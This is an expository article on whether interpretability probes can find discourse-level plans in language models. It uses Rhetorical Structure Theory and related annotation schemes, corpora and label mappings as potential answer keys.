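# Probing language models for discourse-level plans using annotated rhetorical structure

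## Plans, hidden states and probes

Large language models write essays, reports and stories that hold together over many paragraphs, although they produce the text one small piece at a time. Researchers do not yet know whether a model partway through an argument has internal states that correspond to the part it has not yet written. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, researchers have looked for such states mostly at the scale of a word or a rhyme. Longer passages are harder to study because each has a role in its text, such as supporting a claim or conceding a point, and that role is often unstated. Linguists have annotated thousands of texts for these roles. Their annotations might serve as an answer key in a search for *discourse-level plans*, which are internal states of a model that concern the role or organization of passages it has not yet written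 and that shape how it writes them.

### How a model writes

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. In this example it picks "all", appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Repeating these steps produces a whole essay, and each step depends only on the text so far, called the *prefix*.

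Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called *layers*. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a *hidden state*. The model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so every token of text brings some 131,000 numbers with it. Each layer makes two additions to the vector, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

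new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

*Attention* brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, giving some much weight and others almost none. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that attention is the only path between positions. A token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a model has a plan for its fifth paragraph by the end of its second, the plan is in hidden states at or before that point. It can affect the fifth paragraph only through later positions attending to those states or through its influence on the words in between.

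### Reading a hidden state

Nobody can interpret a hidden state of 4,096 numbers by eye, so researchers usually use a *probe*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* explains the method using the sentiment of a text as its example. The researcher runs the model on labeled texts such as "This movie was terrible", saves the hidden states from some layer, and trains a classifier on them while keeping the model frozen. The researcher then tests the classifier on texts it has not seen.

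The classifier is often linear. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write it as

p = softmax(W**h** + **b**)

where **h** is the hidden state at one layer and one position. The matrix W has a row of weights for each label and **b** has one number for each label, so that every label gets a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and **b**, and nothing else, to raise the probability of the correct labels.

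In a toy example, the hidden state has only two numbers, **h** = (2, −1), and the labels are "negative" and "positive". Training has given "negative" the weights (1, −0.5) and a constant of 0, and "positive" the weights (0.5, 1) and a constant of 0.5. The scores are then 2.5 and 0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the probe predicts "negative". A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

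Sentiment is a property of text that the model has already read, but a probe's label can also describe later text. For example, a probe can be trained to predict some fact about the eighth sentence from the same hidden state at the end of the fifth. This tests whether information about the eighth sentence is available three sentences early. Ma and Rui use this method on rhyming couplets, predicting the last word of the model's second line from the hidden state at the line break after the first.

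High accuracy on such a test shows that a linear formula can extract the information, but, as Bau Lab warns, it does not prove that the model uses it. Labels from the future add a further difficulty, because the prefix completely determines the hidden states, so they cannot contain anything that the prefix does not already imply. Sion (2026) concludes in *Before the Choice* that the question is how the model has organized the information in its input and whether it acts on it, and that answering this must include a comparison with what one could reconstruct from the input alone. Sion's first experiment used small symbolic worlds and looked for traces of the path that a model had *not* chosen. The probe reached an accuracy of 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice. Without the baseline, a higher score from the probe would have been hard to interpret.

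### What counts as a plan

The least demanding definition of planning in use is decodability. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if one can decode information about the content at that scale from the model's activations (its internal values) before the model generates it. They chose this definition because it is testable and assumes no particular mechanism. By this definition, even a model with 3 billion parameters plans a little, since their decoders recovered roughly as much about the next paragraph as its first five tokens would reveal. They also name two weaknesses. A sufficiently complex probe might use correlations to infer a plan that does not exist, and a failed probe does not rule out a plan that the method cannot read.

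Limiting the probe's complexity does not fully remove the first weakness. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the model's hidden state just after the 6, a probe could very likely predict that the fifth number from there will be 16, and with enough training examples it could do the same for the fiftieth. Yet the model needs only the current number and a rule for adding two. It does not represent the 16 at that point, and the probe has learned the step from 6 to 16 from its own training data.

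Ordinary prose often has this regularity. If a writer has announced three reasons and just finished the first, the second will probably come next. A hidden state that records only "list of reasons, first one done" would let a probe predict the role of the next paragraph, and perhaps of the one after. That counts as planning under the decodability definition, but it seems fairer to say that the text is predictable and the model has tracked its position in it.

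One might instead ask whether the model computed the information in order to help produce later text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two possibilities in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In *pre-caching*, the model computes features that are expected to help at later positions, even if they are irrelevant to the current token. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the current token also happen to be the ones that later positions need.

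It may seem odd that pre-caching could arise at all, given that models learn by predicting the next token. The explanation lies in how training assigns credit. Training reduces the sum of the prediction errors at all positions. Because position *j* attends to the hidden states before it, the error at *j* depends partly on what the model computed at an earlier position *i*. The training signal is therefore a double sum:

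total gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ (effect of the computation at *i* on the error at *j*)

The terms with *j* = *i* reward helping with the immediate prediction, and those with *j* > *i* reward leaving information useful for later predictions. Wu and colleagues delete the *j* > *i* terms, a method they call myopic training, and measure how much worse the resulting model predicts.

On an artificial task, normal and myopic training gave very different results. The model received a stream of random numbers and at some positions had to give the sum of a sine function over the previous ten. A small transformer can do this by computing each sine as the number arrives, even though it is of no use for the current answer. Models trained normally did this, while those trained myopically did little better than a model that always answers zero. On English text the difference was much smaller. The 124-million-parameter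 version of GPT-2 reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not look back at earlier tokens. Myopic training therefore kept nearly all the benefit of earlier text without rewarding the model for preparing it, which fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The gap grew with model size in a second family of models, though the largest of these had only 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

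Rofin and colleagues report evidence for both pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In tiny models that they trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger increase than in GPT-2. Lost grammatical information does not explain the increase, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well with or without myopic training. The feature that did depend on pre-caching was a token's position in the original story, which is at least loosely related to the text's structure. But in Gemma 2, a much larger pretrained model, features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to decoding upcoming tokens than features used to predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They also describe a third explanation, circuit sharing, in which a feature that is useful at one position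 also appears where it has no use, because the model applies the same weights at every position. A feature with no present use is therefore only weak evidence that the model is preparing for later tokens.

None of this work covers passage-length text. Both sets of training experiments on natural text used 64-token sequences, a few sentences at most, and the decoding test in Gemma 2 extended up to five tokens ahead. Pre-caching is also less than a plan in the everyday sense, because the transformer that stores sines is saving an intermediate result without selecting any of its later output.

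Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard with two causal conditions. The first, *forward planning*, requires that the model represent a token or concept and that this representation cause the model to produce it somewhere after the next token. The second, *backward planning*, requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context into which the token or concept fits. Their standard example is completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun, so a model that gets "an" right for the right reason must already represent "accountant" in some form and use that representation to choose between "a" and "an".

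The second condition rules out many cases. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may well represent "Austin" before it writes "is", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. But "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so the representation did not affect the text leading up to "Austin".

Other causal definitions require slightly less than this. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model picks a word, such as a rhyme, only when it reaches it. For planning, they require that suppressing an early feature change the next token and at least one token in between, and also remove the later target. It is easier to check that the words in between change than that they fit, but it is also a weaker requirement.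 Ma and Rui use a two-step scheme. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" if swapping in the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. The swap tests for forward planning but not backward planning.

### From words to passages

Under the stricter definition, a discourse-level plan is a state that shapes the writing. For example, a model might be partway through an editorial that will concede its opponents' best point in the fourth paragraph. Forward planning would mean that some state at the end of the second paragraph causes the concession, which would not appear without it. Backward planning would mean that the state also affects the third paragraph, perhaps by making the editorial's main claim more guarded so that the concession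 does not contradict it.

Looking for such a state requires labels. When the target is a word such as "accountant", the finished text provides the label, but no token reliably marks a passage as a concession. Pochinkov and colleagues scored their decoders largely on whether the decoded paragraph matched the real one in subject and detail. This suits their purpose but doesn't measure the paragraph's role in an argument. A paragraph that defends a carbon tax and one that admits its costs share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but their roles are opposite.

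Discourse annotation records the role each passage plays in a text. In one widely used framework, Rhetorical Structure Theory, annotators join all the clauses of a text into a single tree and label each link with a relation such as evidence or concession. Can a researcher use these labels to work out what a probe at the end of one passage should find about the role of a passage the model has not yet written?

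## How annotation schemes describe the organization of a text

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) began as a design for computer programs that write text. In *Discourse Structures for Text Generation*, Mann argued that such programs need a theory of text organization, and proposed one in which every region of a text has a central part and satellites related to it. In *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, Mann and Thompson (1988) gave the theory new definitions and presented it as a way to describe natural texts. Annotators now use it to describe finished texts.

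### Building an RST tree

The following paragraph argues for closing a street. The numbers mark its clauses.

> [1] The city should close Mill Street to cars. [2] Traffic there has doubled [3] and two cyclists were hurt last year. [4] Shop owners object [5] because they fear losing customers, [6] but sales rose after a similar closure on Oak Street.

An annotator first cuts the text into *elementary discourse units* (EDUs), which are roughly clauses. The phrase "after a similar closure on Oak Street" has no verb, so it stays inside unit 6. If the writer had written "after the city closed Oak Street" instead, that clause would be a seventh unit under many guidelines.

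The annotator then joins neighboring units into larger spans. Each join involves two decisions. One is which member is more central to the text. The central member is the *nucleus* and the supporting one is the *satellite*, though two equal members can both be nuclei. The other decision is what to call the relation between them. In the Mill Street text there are five joins:

1. Units 2 and 3 are two facts about the same street, and neither depends on the other. Both are nuclei, and the relation is *list*.
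2. The span 2–3 gives the reader grounds for accepting unit 1, so it is a satellite of 1. The relation is *evidence*.
3. Unit 5 explains unit 4 and is its satellite. The relation is *cause*.
4. The writer concedes 4–5 and answers it with 6. Unit 6 is the nucleus, and the relation is *concession*.
5. The span 4–6 supports 1–3, as a second piece of *evidence*.

After the fifth join one tree covers the whole text:

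```
1–6
├── 1–3   nucleus
│   ├── 1     nucleus
│   └── 2–3   satellite (evidence)
│       ├── 2     nucleus (list)
│       └── 3     nucleus (list)
└── 4–6   satellite (evidence)
    ├── 4–5   satellite (concession)
    │   ├── 4     nucleus
    │   └── 5     satellite (cause)
    └── 6     nucleus
```

Annotators check each relation's definition against the text. Davis (1999), in *a summary of Mann and Thompson's RST relations*, lists the conditions for evidence: the reader does not sufficiently believe the nucleus, does believe the satellite, and believes the nucleus more because of it. A reader who doubts that the city should close the street but accepts that traffic has doubled meets the first two conditions. One condition for concession is that the writer does not deny the satellite. Annotators therefore have to infer the writer's aims and the reader's beliefs from the text.

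*eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) spells out the formal rules. Every word belongs to exactly one EDU, every link has exactly one label, only neighboring spans can join, and no link may cross another. These rules sometimes force annotators to choose. Unit 6, about rising sales on Oak Street, mainly answers the fear in unit 5, but the tree links it to the whole span 4–5. Another annotator might reasonably join spans 2–3 and 4–6 first, as two equal arguments, and attach the pair to unit 1.

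The distinction between nucleus and satellite also gives a rough measure of how central a unit is, namely the number of satellite links between it and the top of the tree. The count is 0 for unit 1, the most central, 1 for units 2, 3 and 6, 2 for unit 4, and 3 for unit 5. Zeldes and colleagues recount that early summarization programs relied on this property, because deleting satellites shortens a text while keeping its main points. Deleting units 4 and 5 here leaves the proposal, the traffic, the injuries and the sales on Oak Street, which is a fair summary.

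Nesting matters when searching for plans because what comes next can be correctly described at several levels. Suppose a model has written units 1 to 3, and the next unit reports an objection. That objection is part of a concession, which is part of a passage that supports the writer's proposal. A probe for the nearest relation and a probe for the passage's role in the whole document would need different labels for the same hidden state.

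### The same text in other schemes

Annotators for the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) look for *connectives*, words such as "because" that signal a relation, and mark the two stretches of text that each one relates, called its arguments. They do not build a tree. In the Mill Street text, "and" signals a conjunction, "because" a reason and "but" a concession. Where there is no connective between neighboring sentences, annotators choose one that would fit and record an *implicit* relation. "Because" would fit between the first sentence and the second, and "however" might fit between the second and the third.

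This gives about as many relations as the tree has, but none of them links 4–6 as a whole to the proposal to close the street. PDTB arguments also contain only the text that the relation needs. The first argument of "but" might be unit 5 alone, since higher sales contradict the fear of losing customers rather than the fact that shop owners object. Zeldes and colleagues consider the lack of higher-level structure a major shortcoming of the PDTB. They add that leaving it out makes annotation easier, which has helped other groups build large corpora in languages such as Chinese and Turkish.

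In Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), annotators cover the whole text, as in RST, but draw a graph rather than a tree, so a unit can have several relations and links may cross. Zeldes and colleagues give the example "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", where the second sentence both continues the story and contrasts with the first. In the Mill Street text, an SDRT annotator could link unit 4 directly to unit 1, since the owners object to the closure. Unit 6 could have one link to the fear it contradicts and another to the proposal it supports. SDRT distinguishes subordinating relations, such as elaboration, from coordinating ones, such as contrast, but does not mark nuclei. Both kinds of relation can hold at the same time, so the graph does not rank units by importance as an RST tree does.

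Zeldes and colleagues' Enhanced RST (eRST) keeps the RST tree and adds two things, one of which is a set of secondary links that may cross the tree. These links are needed for cases like a Wall Street Journal story about a company's bid, in which one clause contains both "but" and "then". The RST tree has a temporal relation to match "then" but nothing to match "but", which probably signals a concession. An annotator may add a secondary link only where the text clearly signals it, usually with a connective that has no matching relation in the tree. In their corpus, 895 of 6,920 connectives (about 13%) had no such match. Under plain RST, a probe that had learned to expect a concession after every "but" would sometimes be scored as wrong when it had found a real relation.

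The second addition is a record of what signals each relation. In the Mill Street text, an annotator would mark the connectives "and", "because" and "but" as signals. All three match relations in the tree, so eRST adds no secondary links for them. Signals also include question marks, pronouns, changes of tense and pairs of related words, and an annotator might count "close" and "closure" as such a pair. These marks help anyone testing a model separate relations that the wording signals from those a reader has to infer.

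Argument schemes describe a narrower range of texts. Annotators label clauses as claims or premises and record which clauses support or attack others. Here unit 1 is the main claim, and units 2 and 3 each support it. Unit 4 attacks the claim, 5 supports 4, and 6 attacks 5. The objection counts as an attack in this scheme, whereas in the RST tree it is part of a passage that supports the claim. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model that represented one might not do well on a test built from the other.

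Narrative schemes describe which events happen, in what order, and what they change. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) uses two collections of news texts in which annotators ordered pairs of events in time. TimeBank-Dense covers events in adjacent sentences, and TDDiscourse covers events further apart. For the Mill Street text, such an annotation would place the closure of Oak Street before the rise in sales. Other narrative schemes also mark changes of state, such as a character learning a secret. A writer's plan for a story may consist largely of such changes, but RST relations are too general to capture them. For example, the discovery of a murderer and the arrival of a train can both be steps in a *sequence*.

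The table compares what each scheme offers as a target for a probe.

| Scheme | Local relation | Nesting | Centrality | Role in the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | One label per link | Full tree | Nucleus and satellite at every join | Yes, from the path up the tree |
| eRST | Sometimes several, with the signaling words | Same tree, plus links that cross it | As in RST | As in RST |
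| PDTB | Yes, with the connective that signals or would fit it | None over the document | None | None |
| SDRT | Sometimes several between the same units | Groups of units in a graph | No ranking | Partly, by tracing links through the graph |
| Argument | Support or attack | Chains of premises | Main claim | Yes, for argumentative passages |
| Narrative | Order of events, sometimes cause | Usually none | Usually none | Place in the timeline |

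PDTB labels could be used to test whether a model anticipates how its next sentence will relate to the current one. RST and argument schemes are better candidates for testing whether it anticipates the role of a coming passage in an essay. RST's annotated texts are far more varied than those of a scheme limited to arguments.

### The corpora

The usual benchmark for programs that predict RST trees is the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT), a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. The PDTB covers a much larger set of articles from the same newspaper, including nearly all of those in RST-DT. The Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) is more varied. Students annotate its texts as part of a university course, and it grows every year. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) uses a version with 275 documents in sixteen genres, including interviews, travel guides, academic writing,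 fiction, speeches, courtroom transcripts and essays.

*The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of these and many other corpora. The GUM figures are for a slightly earlier version, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Corpus | Scheme | Genre | Documents | Tokens | Relations | Tokens per document |
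|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT | RST | News | 385 | 208,912 | 19,778 | 543 |
| GUM | eRST | Mixed | 255 | 254,890 | 30,747 | 1,000 |
| PDTB | PDTB | News | 2,162 | 1,173,379 | 47,792 | 543 |
| Potsdam Commentary Corpus | RST | German newspaper commentaries | 176 | 32,836 | 2,665 | 187 |
| STAC | SDRT | Chat during an online game | 1,101 | 52,271 | 12,271 | 47 |

These are small numbers for a study of long-range planning. The Potsdam commentaries are attractive because they are arguments, but they average under 200 tokens. The version of GUM that Zeldes and colleagues describe had 19 fiction documents of about 920 tokens each. By the counts of Braud and colleagues, about a third of the English text with full RST trees is news, where the order of the parts depends heavily on convention. A probe that predicted the next part of a news story well might have learned only the usual order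 of those parts.

DISRPT, which Braud and colleagues assembled for a competition between discourse programs, contains 39 datasets in 16 languages and six frameworks. The datasets have about 311,600 labeled relations in total, but some texts appear under two frameworks and are counted twice. Because of this overlap, the organizers changed how the PDTB is divided into training and test articles for 2025, to keep test articles in one corpus out of the training set of the other. Anyone who trains a probe on both corpora needs the same precaution, since the overlap can distort the results.

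DISRPT's shared format lists pairs of related units but, as Gessler and Zeldes note, does not include the trees. A researcher can get the local relation for each pair from DISRPT, but has to go back to the original corpora to find a passage's role in the document.

### Translating labels between schemes

Pooling the corpora would give a probe more examples, but their labels do not match. Braud and colleagues counted 306 labels in the 2023 edition of DISRPT. Published counts differ even for a single corpus. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025) gives 56 relations for RST-DT, which researchers usually reduce to 18 classes. Zeldes and colleagues give 78, including subtypes and variants that differ in which member is the nucleus.

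In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the labels of four frameworks to 17 classes so that they could probe 23 language models with a single set. Two classes, *temporal* and *structuring*, belong to no larger group. *Structuring* covers lists and other ways of arranging a text. Six classes concern content (framing, attribution, mode, reformulation, comparison and elaboration), and six are causal or argumentative (causal, adversative, explanation, evaluation, contingency and enablement). The last three cover changes of topic, adjustments to the topic, and pairs such as question and answer.

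This mapping causes two problems on the Mill Street text. One is that the *adversative* class includes both concession and contrast, so it doesn't distinguish a writer who grants that shop owners object and then answers them from one who merely contrasts two streets. A test of whether a model has planned a concession needs that distinction.

The second problem is that units 2 and 3 get different "unified" labels depending on the source scheme. In RST their relation is a list, which Eichin and colleagues assign to *structuring*, while in the PDTB it is a conjunction, which they assign to *topic-change*. Since RST-DT and the PDTB share articles, the training data for a probe that uses both could contain the same pair of clauses with both labels. Some of the probe's errors would then come from the mapping rather than the language model.

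Braud and colleagues also settled on 17 classes, but a different set. Five discourse specialists drew up the list, which separates concession from contrast and groups lists with conjunctions, fixing both of the Mill Street problems. Other inconsistencies remain. The PDTB's "reason" falls under their *cause* class and SDRT's "explanation" under *explanation*, though either label could describe the link between units 4 and 5. Their *explanation* class also merges evidence with motivation, the relation for a passage that makes the reader want to act. Unit 1 recommends an action, so annotators might well disagree about which of the two applies to 2–3. Merging them loses a real distinction, but it also keeps that disagreement from adding noise to the labels.

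The DISRPT format records the direction of each relation separately from its class name, so one can still tell a cause from a result after the two are merged into one class. But some corpora have only a general *temporal* label, so Braud and colleagues dropped the distinction between events that happen together and events that follow one another, which is a serious loss for stories.

An alternative to merging is to describe relations by their features. The Cognitive approach to Coherence Relations, one of the frameworks that Zeldes and colleagues survey, breaks each relation into five choices:

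- whether it is positive or negative
- whether it is causal or merely additive
- whether it links facts or involves someone's reasoning
- whether the cause or premise comes first
- whether it involves time

The concession in the Mill Street text is negative and causal, because one would expect a closure to lose customers and the opposite happened. The evidence in 2–3 and the cause in 5 are positive and causal, and both follow what they support. They differ in that 2–3 backs a recommendation and 5 explains a fact. A probe could predict each feature separately, and a corpus that lacked one feature could still supply the others. Braud and colleagues considered decomposing relations in this way for DISRPT but judged that it would take substantial work and change the task too much.

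Chistova trained one parser on 18 RST treebanks in 11 languages, keeping each treebank's labels rather than translating them. The parser scores every label that occurs in any treebank, but a mask lowers the scores of labels foreign to the current treebank so far that the parser never selects them. The parser can therefore learn relations with the same name, such as elaboration, from several treebanks while preserving each treebank's distinctions. With the correct EDUs supplied, it scored 49.3 on relations with the mask and 47.0 without it. The full system did better than separate parsers on 16 of the 18 treebanks. A probe could work in the same way, with one row of weights for each label in the pool and a softmax over only the current corpus's labels.

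None of these methods deals with differences in the units themselves. Chistova's parser worked best with a separate segmentation component for each treebank, because the treebanks define EDUs differently. From the counts in Braud and colleagues, an EDU averages about 8 tokens in GUM and 22 in a corpus of scholarly debate, where some segments exceed 2,000 tokens. A probe for the relation three EDUs ahead would reach about 24 tokens ahead in the first corpus and 67 in the second, so a difference in its accuracy between them could be due to distance alone.

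## Whether a rhetorical tree records a writer's plan

Many people who work with RST treat the tree as a record of what the writer set out to do, although annotators do not need to know how the writer produced the text. The definitions of the relations and the first programs that used them give this view some support. If it is right, a tree might also show what a language model had prepared before it wrote a passage.

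### Intended effects

RST defines a relation partly by the effect that the writer presumably wants to have on the reader. The table applies the definition of concession from the RST site's *Definitions* page to the shop owners' objection and the reply to it in the Mill Street text (units 4–6).

| Part of the definition | Condition | Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | The writer has positive regard for it | The writer believes that sales rose |
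| Satellite | The writer does not claim that it is false | The writer does not deny the owners' fear |
| Both together | The writer acknowledges an apparent conflict, and seeing that the two are compatible raises the reader's regard for the nucleus | The owners may be sincerely afraid, and sales may still rise |
| Intended effect | The reader's positive regard for the nucleus increases | The reader gives more weight to the sales on Oak Street |

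"Positive regard" covers belief, approval and the desire to act. Analysts can only infer these attitudes, so according to the RST site, each condition implicitly means that the analyst finds it plausible that the author found the condition plausible.

Concession, evidence and motivation are *presentational* relations, which a writer uses to make the reader more inclined to believe, accept or do something. *Subject-matter* relations, such as cause and sequence, are intended only to make the reader recognize the relation. One relation, *joint*, has no conditions and no intended effect. In the Mill Street tree, the two evidence links and the concession are presentational, while the list and the cause are not. The label "cause" on unit 5 records that fear explains the objection, but not why the writer mentioned the fear. The writer may have mentioned it in order to answer it in unit 6.

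Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson (1989) argue in *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis* that a text seems unified because readers see all its parts as contributing to a single purpose of the writer. Strictly speaking, they add, relations hold between the meanings and intentions that the words express. In one of their examples, a letter to a computer magazine about a tax program it had published, the writer claims that the program really works, then reports that its result matched a hand calculation to the penny. An analyst who labels the report as evidence is judging that the writer included it to make the claim more believable. Since every part of a text gets such a label, a complete tree gives a plausible reason for each part.

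In *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure*, Stede, Taboada and Das (2017) define an RST analysis as "the reconstruction of the author's plan from the perspective of the reader". They accept that different readers may reconstruct different plans with equal justification.

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) presents a separate theory in which purposes are even more central. It describes a discourse by three linked structures: the sequence of utterances, the purposes behind its segments, and what the participants are attending to at each point. A larger purpose *dominates* a smaller one if achieving the smaller one helps to achieve the larger. One purpose *satisfaction-precedes* another if the speaker must achieve it first. In the Mill Street text, the purpose of units 4–6 might be to stop the owners' objection from putting the reader off.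 The purpose of the whole paragraph, to win support for the closure, would dominate that one.

All of these accounts concern what a writer is trying to do with a passage, which doesn't require a plan made in advance. The person who wrote to the magazine may have thought of the hand calculation only after claiming that the program works. The evidence label and the analyst's guess about its purpose would still be correct, even though the writer had no plan for the second sentence while composing the first.

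### A program that plans with RST relations

In some early text generators, the tree existed before the text. In *Planning Coherent Multisentential Text*, Hovy (1988) describes a planner that arranges pieces of content into a paragraph before another program, Penman, puts them into English. Hovy remarks that Mann and Thompson's work was purely descriptive and that using the relations to generate text requires "a shift of focus". The intended effect of a relation becomes a goal, and its conditions become requirements that the planner must meet.

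Hovy's worked example is the *purpose* relation, which the planner uses to produce a sentence about a system that scans a computer program in order to find opportunities to transform it. In simplified form, the operator is:

```
PURPOSE
Nucleus:    there is an action                  (scanning)
            somebody performs it                (the system)
Satellite:  there is a state                    (opportunities exist)
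            the actor wants it                  (the system seeks them)
            the action leads to a second one    (scanning leads to finding)
            the second action concerns the state (finding the opportunities)
Effect:     the hearer knows that the actor expects
            the action to lead to the state, and
            that this is the purpose of the action
```

Each line describes what the speaker assumes both parties believe. If the hearer does not yet know that scanning leads to finding, that line becomes a new goal, and the planner searches for material that would convey it.

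The whole procedure runs from the top of the tree down. Suppose a user has asked how the system improves a program. An advisory program supplies seven pieces of content and a goal, which is for the user to know the sequence of steps. The planner then works as follows:

1. It finds relations whose intended effects match the goal. Here *sequence* is one.
2. It checks which pieces of content meet the conditions of each relation.
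3. It puts any unmet conditions on an agenda as new goals, and repeats the first two steps for them.
4. When it has used all the content or satisfied all the goals, it compares the trees it has built and prefers those with the least unused content and the fewest unmet goals.
5. It sends the best tree to Penman, which writes the pieces in order and expresses the relations with words such as "then", "in particular" and "in order to".

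Seven pieces can stand in 5,040 different orders. The relations left only three candidate paragraphs.

This tree is a plan in a demanding sense, because it is in the program's memory before the first sentence and determines the order of everything that follows. An annotator could probably recover most of it from the connectives in the resulting paragraph. The program's design, which anyone can inspect, is what justifies calling the tree a plan, but a different design could have produced the same paragraph. Hovy describes two other designs. McKeown's earlier generator filled in templates for stereotypical paragraphs, so the organization was fixed before there was any content. A brute-force program could write out all 5,040 orders and pick a coherent one, so the organization would come from a selection at the end. If all three programs produced the same words, annotators would have no basis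 for giving them different trees.

One plan can also lead to different texts. In another of Hovy's examples, Penman could generate a report of a ship's movements in either one sentence or three from the same content, because the planner included no theory of where sentences should end. Hovy had also formalized only about 20% of the RST relations at that point, and doubted that anyone could fully represent a relation like motivation. His planner shows that a producer can have an RST tree as its plan, at least for explanations of a few sentences, but it is weak evidence that writers in general do.

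### Two trees for one passage

Generators that kept only an RST tree had trouble answering users' follow-up questions. Moore and Paris found this with an advisory dialogue system, which could not clarify or elaborate properly because the tree did not fully record the purpose of each statement. *A Problem for RST* (Moore and Pollack, 1992) traces this difficulty to the rule that each pair of neighboring spans gets a single relation.

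Moore and Pollack's first example is "George Bush supports big business" followed by "He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." The first sentence is evidence for the second, since it gives the hearer a reason to believe that the president will veto the bill. It is equally a *volitional cause*, since supporting big business could motivate a veto. They call the evidence relation *intentional*, because it concerns the effect on the hearer, and the causal relation *informational*, because it concerns the events.

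A hearer may need either relation to work out the other. Someone who knows that the bill would put strict environmental controls on manufacturers can see why Bush would oppose it, and concludes that the speaker is offering evidence. Another hearer may never have heard of the bill but has just denied that Bush will veto anything before the election. This hearer expects evidence, and so concludes that the bill is bad for big business.

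So far this is a problem of missing labels, and adding a second label to each link might solve it. Moore and Pollack's other example rules that out. A speaker says three things to someone with whom they share a home:

- (a) Come home by five.
- (b) Then the two of them can get to the hardware store before it closes.
- (c) That way they can finish the bookshelves tonight.

Suppose that the speaker is secretly planning a surprise party and wants the hearer home early. The bookshelves are a reason to go to the store, and the two together are a reason to come home:

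```
Intentional
a–c
├── a     nucleus
└── b–c   satellite (motivation)
    ├── b     nucleus
    └── c     satellite (motivation)
```

As a description of events, the same words have another structure. Coming home by five is a condition for going to the store, and both are conditions for finishing the bookshelves:

```
Informational
a–c
├── a–b   satellite (condition)
│   ├── a     satellite (condition)
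│   └── b     nucleus
└── c     nucleus
```

The two trees group the units differently, so relabeling one cannot produce the other. They also rank the units in opposite order. The number of satellite links from the top, counted as for the Mill Street text, is 0, 1 and 2 for (a), (b) and (c) in the intentional tree, and 2, 1 and 0 in the informational tree. A probe that correctly identified the most central unit under one analysis would therefore be picking the least central unit under the other.

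The text doesn't mention the party, but the party affects what the speaker says next. Moore and Pollack consider a shorter version with only (a) and (b), and imagine the hearer replying that they don't need to go to the store because a friend has lent them a saw. A speaker who only wanted to reach the store in time can drop the request, but one who is planning a party has to repeat it with a new excuse, such as a coming storm. Both speakers have used the same words up to that point, and a single informational tree would fit both.

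### Replies to the objection

Mann and Thompson anticipated part of the problem. They wrote that when two relations fit, the analyst should choose the one that matches the writer's purpose. Moore and Pollack answer that all discourse is ultimately meant to change the hearer's mind in some way, so an analyst who applied the rule consistently would use only presentational relations and leave out the informational ones.

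Stede and colleagues accept that loss, at least for editorials. When a pragmatic relation (roughly, a presentational one) and a semantic relation both fit, their annotators choose the pragmatic one because it contributes more to the reconstructed plan. This policy is reasonable for a study of argument, and it would at least give a probe trained on the labels a consistent target. But it does not help annotators discover a purpose that the text conceals, like the surprise party.

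Some of their other rules have little to do with the writer. When several arguments support one claim, annotators join the arguments in a list before attaching them to the claim. In the Mill Street text, this rule would pair units 2–3 with units 4–6 instead of completing 1–3 first. This matters when searching for plans because, at the end of unit 3, the tree that follows the rule is halfway through a list, while the other has a finished argument. Stede and colleagues chose between them by convention, which helps consistency but isn't based on any fact about the writer.

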